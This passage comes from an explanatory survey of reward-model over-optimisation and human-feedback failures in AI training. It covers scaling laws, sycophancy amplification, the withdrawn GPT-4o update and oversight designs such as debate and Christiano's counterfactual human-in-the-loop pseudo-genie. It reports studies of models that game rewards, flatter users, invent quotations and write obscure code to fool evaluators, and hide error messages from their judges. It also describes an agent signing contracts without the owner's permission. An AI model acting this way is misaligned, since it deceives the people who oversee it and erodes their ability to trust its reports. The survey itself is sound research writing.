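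Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policy was allowed to move further from its starting point. With the loosest limits on this movement, the policies often performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The decline began before the model had seen any comparison twice, so repeated exposure cannot explain it.

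The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, so the data were not enough to distinguish between them.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline using an example with three possible answers. Suppose labellers compare the first and second answers twice, and each wins once. A policy fits these data as long as it favours neither of the two. It could give each of them half the time, or it could nearly always give the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some of them favour answers that no labeller saw. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, whereas in DPO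 the policy does so itself.

### How the ceiling rises with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their formula, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

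They prove this for a simplified world. It contains a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response has a chance p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. Someone picks M pairs of responses without knowing their rewards and records which of each pair is better. A policy may use these comparisons in any way at all, but may move no more than K nats from a starting policy that ignores reward. Its average gain is then at most

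σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

If reward under the initial policy is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, raising its average by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. A policy within K nats of the initial one can therefore raise average reward by at most σ√(2K). This also accounts for the early part of the curves in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), where gold reward rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

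The limit from M follows from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing an unexamined one yields only the average reward. At best, the policy finds the best examined response that suits the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM such responses. The highest of N independent draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an unexamined response.

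For large budgets, a simple scheme comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. With 100,000 comparisons, for example, one can rank 447 responses by comparing every pair, then choose the best one that suits the prompt. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The square root of a logarithm grows even more slowly than the logarithm. The table gives the ceiling in units of σ when K is large enough to ignore.

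| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 2.47 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 3.90 |
| 26,000,000 | 5.96 | 4.66 |

If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 9%. The last row is the scale of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models whose developers combined human checking with AI judges to assemble 26 million pairs. It has 260 times as many comparisons as the second row, but its ceiling is only 21% higher. Adding comparisons raises the ceiling more when each one bears on few prompts. At p = 0.001, going from 100,000 to a million raises it by 20%.

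The formula also suggests how far to optimise. At p = 1, 100,000 comparisons can support at most 12.2 nats of useful divergence, and every tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats. Divergence beyond that limit cannot raise the ceiling and may expose the policy to the proxy's errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, which made 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on subsets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

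For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height. Growth proportional to M explained 57% and growth proportional to √M explained 80%, so the experiment rules out any simple proportionality. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than the square root when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. With noise-free labels, tests on the two larger proxies favoured the square root. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M and diverge only slowly. Extrapolated from M = 300,000 comparisons to 26 million, log M predicts a further gain of 72% of the gain already measured, and its square root predicts 57%.

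The agreement between theory and experiment is somewhat surprising, because the theory leaves out generalisation, the main reason for having a reward model. In the theory's simplified world, comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model learns general features of good answers and applies them to answers and prompts it has not seen, as the proxies in this experiment had to do on the 128 new prompts. The parameter p represents this ability only crudely. A reward model that generalises well could in principle exceed the ceiling, so the formula is better evidence of how slowly returns grow than of a hard limit.

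The theorem also does not predict a decline. Its proof uses an ideal proxy, whose score for each response is the best estimate that the comparisons allow. Optimising such a proxy never lowers gold reward on average, though the gain levels off. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates some responses. The formula therefore describes the peak gold reward but does not explain the decline after it. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human labels, or with policy training rather than selection among sampled responses.

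### When success and one kind of failure rise together

All these experiments track an average, and an average can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training it against Robometer, a reward model that judges from camera images whether a robot has followed its instruction, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. The same training with the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, the latter within the margin of error.

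The effect also appeared on a physical robot. With 120 trials for each type, policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on task completion and 8.3% for the untrained policy.

If gold reward is the success rate, this is not over-optimisation, because proxy and gold both rose. But suppose the owner dislikes a wrong drawer as much as they value a right one, and is indifferent to attempts that achieve nothing. Training against Robometer then left the owner no better off (10.2 − 10.9 = −0.7), while training on task completion gained 12.3 points. Whether a policy has passed its peak gold reward can therefore depend on how finely the gold standard distinguishes between failures.

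Developers usually check that the reward model can tell success from failure and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. It scored successful attempts above failed ones 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts in which little happened, which are easy to spot. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

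The e^(r/β) rule explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score for its type, then at β = 0.5 the rule would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while attempts that achieve little would become less common. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore increase even if the reward model scores them below successes, as long as it scores them above what the policy would otherwise have done.

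Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The robot tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer scored decoy stacks above target stacks in one of three layouts, and the researchers predicted that decoy stacking would spread only in that layout. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts there and fell to zero in the other two.

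They propose that developers run a check in advance by collecting a few hundred attempts from the starting policy, sorting them by outcome, and seeing whether any known failure scores above the attempts it competes with. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original position, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts, and training raised their share by only 1.9 percentage points. Because the outcomes came from the simulator's physical state, these results do not depend on a learned gold model. However, the check only works for failures that somebody has already thought of.

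### How far gold models can stand in for people

The other measurements in this section rely on gold models, which also make mistakes. On the sponge riddle, best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. Many people would call that a mistake, but the experiment counts it as an improvement. A gold model and a proxy may also make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same family of language models, as in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues give this correlation as a reason their results might not transfer to people. If both models overrate the same bad answers, the experiment will understate over-optimisation.

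In one setting of the story-writing study, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line at the point in training where the gold model rated that policy highest. The gold model compared stories one pair at a time and had learned from votes on human-written Reddit stories, so nothing in its training penalised using the same opening in every story. When Raychev and colleagues used a different AI judge, it preferred the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

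Researchers still use gold models because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation relied on synthetic settings for this reason. Even *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which examines repeated rounds of relabelling, simulates the human labels with a 7-billion-parameter model.

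Stiennon and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence from real people. They trained summarisation policies to move progressively further from the reference policy and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavy optimisation, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. The rise and fall in quality is therefore not an artefact of gold models, though the study had too few data points to test a formula.

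Companies with many users have since seen similar problems in their products. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In a week-long randomised test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users engaging hardly changed. The team concluded that it had over-optimised and has since kept the reward model's figure for each new version below 65%. The next three versions did better. This limit is based on a single bad release, and engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, which may differ from how good they think its answers are.

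A reward model trained on human labels can quickly go out of date. In the same project, one trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch but only 57.2% in October's. Adding the October comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%. The model being judged had changed between the two batches, and the users' conversations may have changed too. The figures do not separate the two causes.

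In another experiment at Meta, the answers got worse even though the reward model's prediction held up. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji, then gave this score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Predicted and actual approval rose together, so by the standard of heart reactions there was no over-optimisation. But users give hearts for reasons other than the quality of an answer, and the helpfulness score fell as the weight increased. With too much weight on hearts, the assistant began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

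## When human judgements differ from what people want

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgements of short video clips as the training signal. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, and only appeared to grasp it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the video, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

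The problem came from the judgement gap, because the evaluators approved of something they did not want. A more accurate reward model would still have predicted their approval, so it would not have fixed the problem.

### When optimisation makes sycophancy more common

People may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training turns this tendency into sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

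They start from the e^(r/β) rule for the best policy under a KL penalty. Write s for 1/β, the tilt strength, so that a larger s means heavier optimisation. Let g be 1 for a response that shows some behaviour and 0 for any other response, so that the average of g is the share of responses showing it. After optimisation, this share equals the average of g·e^(sr) divided by the average of e^(sr), with both averages taken over the reference policy's responses. Subtracting the original share gives

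change in share = Cov(g, e^(sr)) / average of e^(sr).

The denominator is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance. Optimisation therefore makes any behaviour, good or bad, more common exactly when that behaviour correlates positively with the exponentially weighted reward e^(sr) among the reference policy's responses.

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers agree with a user's false belief, and agreement adds one point of reward, other things being equal. At s = 1, each agreeing answer gets 2.72 times the weight of a correcting one. The share of answers that agree rises to 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or 54%. The table gives the share at other strengths, and for a reference policy that agrees 1% of the time.

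| Tilt strength | Share agreeing, from 30% | Share agreeing, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 3% |
| 3 | 90% | 17% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears if the reference policy hardly ever agrees with false beliefs. The last column shows that this protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger. A limit on KL divergence also gives little protection, because moving from 30% to 54% takes only 0.12 nats and moving from 30% to 90% takes 0.78, whereas experiments on over-optimisation often reach several nats.

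Under weak optimisation, only average rewards matter, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse this effect. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one in a hundred correcting answers is excellent and scores 5, and the rest score 0. If 30% of answers agree at first, that share rises to 39% at optimisation strength s = 0.5, then falls to 32% at s = 1 and 1% at s = 2. If the rare high-scoring answers are sycophantic instead, strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even when weak optimisation reduces it. A developer who checks only average rewards could therefore wrongly predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall.

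Best-of-n follows a similar rule, except that it weights a response by its rank rather than by the size of its score. If agreeing answers always outscore correcting ones, even slightly, best-of-n returns an agreeing answer whenever the sample contains one. If 30% of answers agree before selection, that happens 76% of the time at n = 4 and 97% at n = 10.

### How labellers' preferences become a reward for agreement

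The extra point for agreement can come directly from the labellers. For a pair of answers in which one agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it, the labellers' preference for agreement can be measured as the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller chooses the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that if labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are unlimited comparisons, the average of this measure over all such pairs equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. The reward model therefore accurately reflects the labellers' preference, and training then amplifies it.

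One extra point of reward for the agreeing answer corresponds to labellers choosing it 73% of the time, but a much smaller bias can matter. If they choose it 55% of the time, the extra reward is only 0.2 points. With β = 0.1 (a tilt strength of 10), that raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 76%.

A reward model can favour correction on average even when labellers choose agreement more often, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided choices. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the rest are so plainly harmful that they win 1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of the pairs, but the average log-odds of choosing agreement are slightly negative, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

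A labeller might prefer agreement because it seems kind or supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. In either case, balancing the training prompts between opposing opinions would not remove the bias, since labellers could reward agreement with both sides. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is most likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt.

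One study tested reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers supporting the user had the higher average score, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

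The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher, and applied best-of-n to a different language model. As n grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the drift. The instructions to support the user forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so the agreeing answers may have sounded more confident, and reward models may score confident answers higher. Not every prompt contained a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Because the researchers began with finished reward models, they did not measure how biased the original labellers had been.

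### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

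An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal subtracts half a point for agreeing with a false belief, and user feedback adds one point. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, agreeing lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, agreeing raises it by 0.1 points. At a tilt strength of 10, a policy that began by agreeing 30% of the time would end at 5% under the old weights and 54% under the new ones. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

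Before the launch, the new model generally did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, which it later said was the wrong call. The trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

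OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. On Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions because of the behaviour it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even if user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In its first public statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

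The episode fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, since the people who press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also wrote the prompts. But it does not confirm the conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the changes.

### Human evaluators misled after RLHF

A year earlier, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had directly tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The study used two tasks with known correct answers and models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards.

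In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a general reward model, fitted to people's votes on chatbot answers, or a task-specific one, fitted to people's judgements of such arguments. Then 35 evaluators, who could see the passage, each had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. During training, the researchers rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests, which they chose because their evaluators also relied on simple tests.

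| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to the adapted figure in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy doesn't explain its results. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

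The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found persuasive. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their tests. In one case, its faulty program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but tended to fail the first test a student tried.

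Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. The policy saw so little of the passage that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Neither model could tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could raise the reward only by making the arguments sound better. The original team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

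Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full passages and some smaller changes. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the disappearance of reward hacking must be partly due to the other changes.

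They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the cuts were less severe and affected about a third of the problems. The original experiment still shows that people approved more wrong answers after training. This is weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect, but better evidence that it does when the reward cannot depend on the truth.

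### Judges who see only part of what happened

The same difficulty arises whenever an assistant does work that people can't see, for instance by searching the web or running commands. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while a person judges it by its log. The assistant can hide error messages, so the person has to guess whether a log without errors means success or a concealed failure.

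Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user discovers the error later. A judge who sees a short, clean log thinks success is 75% likely and gives the installation an expected score of 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6 = 3. After a failure, hiding the error raises the judge's score from −4 to 3 but leaves the user 2 points worse off.

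The problem also affects successful installations. The judge gives a clean log 3 points even when the installation worked and was worth 6. If the assistant prints a long log proving its success, which uses up a point's worth of the user's time, the true value drops to 5 but the judge's score rises to 5, so training will favour the long log.

Lang and colleagues call the hidden error deceptive inflation and the needless proof overjustification. Assuming unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the judge, they prove that if RLHF produces a policy that is worse than the best available, it must show at least one of them. For any policy, the average judged value minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that RLHF produces has a judged value at least as high as the best policy's, but a lower true value.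 It must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate or both.

The judge in the example is reasonable at first, since a clean log may well mean success 75% of the time. After training, a clean log always means a hidden failure, because the assistant documents its successes at length. A judge who knew this would give the clean log −6. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the judge knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. In practice, the policy keeps changing, and older judgements stay in the training data.

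### Crediting a judgement to what the judge believed

If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could interpret the evaluator's judgement correctly. If an evaluator approves of the robot hand because they wrongly think it has grasped the object, the approval still shows that they want it to grasp the object. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating the approval as approval of what the evaluator thought the robot did, and training the robot to do that.

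They describe each episode by a list of features, and assume that an evaluator's score is the sum of the features the evaluator believes are present, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to a clip when they believe the hand is near the object and grasping it, and 1 point when they believe it is only near. Being near is then worth 1 point and grasping 4. If the hand in the first clip was really only near, the clip deserves 1 point instead of 5.

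This calculation works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If they always believe that a hand near the object is also grasping it, we can learn from their scores only that the two features together are worth 5. Grasping might account for any share of that value, so the misleading clip could deserve anything from 0 to 5. Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears. Roughly, the evaluator's beliefs must vary in as many independent ways as the combinations of features that can really occur.

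The features can cover more than what a camera misses. A judge may see an entire mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. The same method would apply if developers knew what the judge believed about the proof.

Nobody has an exact list of the features people think in, but Lang and Forré show that a richer belief model can substitute for the true one if it can represent every combination of values and judgements that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tried it. This model would be another learned predictor of people, and optimisation might exploit its errors as it does those of a reward model.

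### Whether better-informed or slower judgement closes the gap

A simpler remedy is to give judges more information or more time. The white lines in the robot videos did this, and full passages helped in the reading task. But the reward model needs the same information as the judges. Wen and colleagues fitted their task-specific reward model to the judgements of people who had no time limit. After a language model was trained against it, evaluators still approved far more wrong answers. A likely reason is that the reward model was not given the passage. Without the information that careful judges had, a reward model can learn only which arguments tend to convince them.

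An adversary can also supply the judge with information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval rose during training while the solutions' accuracy peaked and then fell. In another version, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy held near its peak.

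The peak was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The steadier results with the critic may matter more than the two extra points, since developers who don't have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers limited it to 150 words, which corrected this but left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. The judge was an AI model and the problems had definite answers, so the experiment does not show that critics would help people judge advice or essays.

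When an answer's value depends on its consequences, judges could wait to see them before rating it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes approximating this by showing a person or a language model a simulated outcome before they give feedback. Users who rate a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation are partly rating their own expectations, which the assistant can inflate. They have less reason to reward empty assurances once they have seen whether the product meets their needs. The method depends on the simulation predicting the consequences accurately.

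More information would have helped GPT-4o's users less, because they could already read all of the flattery they approved of. They might have judged it differently if they had thought about it more, and some proposals would score an AI's actions by how much people would approve of them on reflection.

However, reflection may not uncover a settled preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On 200 occasions, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice, and participants failed to object 91% of the time. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

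Wu made the switch after the original choices, so those choices may still have been sound. But the experiment suggests that asking labellers to justify their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes. AI judges were unreliable in a different way. Among 13 of them, the median judge gave up its stated preference under mild social pressure in 91.4% of trials.

Unstable judgements do the most harm where two answers are close. Wu trained reward models on data with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, but reversing them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Wu recommends that labellers state their criteria before they choose, but did not test whether this improves their choices.

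## The pseudo-genie: an AI that follows predicted instructions

Developers could have an AI predict what a person would tell it to do and then do it, instead of training a policy to score well with a reward model. Christiano calls this a pseudo-genie, a name that comes from an earlier classification of powerful AI systems by how much they leave for people to decide.

### Genies, sovereigns and limited tasks

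The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classification in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range goals. Despite the name, a sovereign need not be powerful. *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to the book, points out that an AI working autonomously in an office would count as one.

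Bostrom thought there was little difference between a genie and a sovereign, and the pseudo-genie falls between them. A designer could give a sovereign the goal of following the commands that people would have given a genie, and it would behave much like a genie. A genie that can predict its next command gains little by waiting to hear it.

Yudkowsky uses a stricter notion of a genie, the task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines it as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many about AI safety. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an AI that can "paint all cars pink" without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

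Yudkowsky gives several reasons such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its user questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the task, so its designers can limit its abilities. They also have to explain only what counts as doing the task safely, which may be simpler than explaining everything people value. Even so, Yudkowsky expects these advantages to reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie also creates a lasting moral hazard, because it offers its users great power for as long as they use it.

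With this kind of genie, people decide which orders will serve them in the long run, and the AI carries out those orders.

### Replacing the person's answer with a prediction

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this division of labour in the comments on the task-directed AGI article, where Yudkowsky's reply about the pseudo-genie is dated 31 December (Yudkowsky, 2015). Christiano objected that a genie needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He proposed a way to convert any genie into a system that needs less human involvement.

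The conversion to a pseudo-genie starts with a genie that behaves safely when people are involved. Whenever this genie would consult a person or give them the chance to step in, the pseudo-genie predicts how the person would respond and carries on as if it had received that response. It also consults a real person with some small probability. Christiano's shortest description is "like a genie but follows predicted rather than actual instructions".

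In an earlier comment in the same thread, Christiano describes a slightly different system, which follows the person's actual instruction whenever it consults one. The later version acts on its prediction even then. The two would behave almost identically if consultations were rare, but only the earlier version has to wait for an answer each time it asks.

Yudkowsky thought the conversion moved the long-range thinking into the system's predictions. A genie carries out the goals people give it without needing to model how they chose them. A system that predicts those choices has to reproduce people's reasoning about how a short-term order serves a long-term aim. Christiano replied that the conversion adds no catastrophic failures except those caused by wrong predictions, and Yudkowsky accepted this only with reservations.

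### Three ways to obey

An AI can obey the words of an order, what the person meant by it, or an order that nobody has given. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) illustrates the difference between the first two with an AI agent asked to save money on someone's phone plan. The agent might cancel the plan, which obeys the words because it saves money. An agent that obeyed the meaning would look for a cheaper plan that kept the owner's number and enough data. The post calls the gap between the words and the meaning the "Genie coefficient".

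Closing that gap already requires some knowledge of people. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks systems by how much of this knowledge they have. An AI at the lowest level doesn't understand human intentions, so someone who tells it to cure cancer may have to veto plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient. An AI one level up has some background understanding of what people care about.

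Now suppose nobody has mentioned the phone plan, but the AI notices that the contract will soon renew at a higher price. It predicts that its owner, if asked, would say "switch me to something cheaper", and it makes the switch. An AI that does this is a pseudo-genie in the strict sense. Someone who has given an order can compare the result with what they asked for, but this owner may not learn of the decision until the next bill. If they had stayed with the old network because no other has a signal at their parents' house, the AI has made a mistake without misunderstanding anything anyone said.

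A pseudo-genie can also start from a real order and predict the answers to its own follow-up questions. Suppose the owner does ask for a cheaper plan, and the cheapest one requires a two-year commitment. A genie would ask whether that was acceptable. A pseudo-genie would predict the answer and, if it expected a yes, sign the contract without the owner's permission.

### The counterfactual loop

Christiano described the mechanism in detail in the Arbital essay *Human in counterfactual loop*. People often distinguish between systems that run unsupervised, systems that do what a person tells them, and systems that a person watches and can override. Christiano added a fourth kind, which does what it predicts a person would have told it to do.

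One of the essay's examples is a system that buys and sells assets. Its designers might tell it to buy anything whose price they expect to be higher tomorrow. But the authorities might freeze the asset, or the purchase might be unethical or cause legal trouble, and nobody can list every such exception in advance. Each trade therefore needs some human judgement, which the loop supplies as follows:

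1. The system reaches a decision that calls for human feedback.
2. It flips a biased coin that has a 0.001% chance of landing heads, or one in 100,000.
3. On heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for their judgement, which may arrive long after the trade. On tails, it asks nobody.
4. In both cases, it predicts the feedback that the person would eventually give after heads, and it acts on that prediction.

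The prediction is usually counterfactual, because the coin nearly always lands tails. Christiano argues that it is still an ordinary prediction. As long as the predictor cannot predict how the coin will land, it only has to estimate what the person will say if the coin lands heads. Any useful predictor can make such an estimate.

A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a person about ten times a day. The number would vary by chance, but would fall between 4 and 16 on about 96% of days. If each consultation took 45 minutes, they would average seven and a half hours a day, a full-time job for one person. Reviewing all million decisions for just ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours a day, or roughly 350 full-time workers.

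Because the system doesn't wait for an answer, the overseer can think for hours about a decision the system made in a second. The overseer could even be a group, and Christiano mentions an entire democracy as an extreme case. The system then predicts a considered judgement, which might be better than the snap judgement of someone approving each trade as it happened. Christiano proposes a way to test this in some settings. Researchers would record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate on it at length, and check whether the system or a person deciding quickly better predicted their conclusion.

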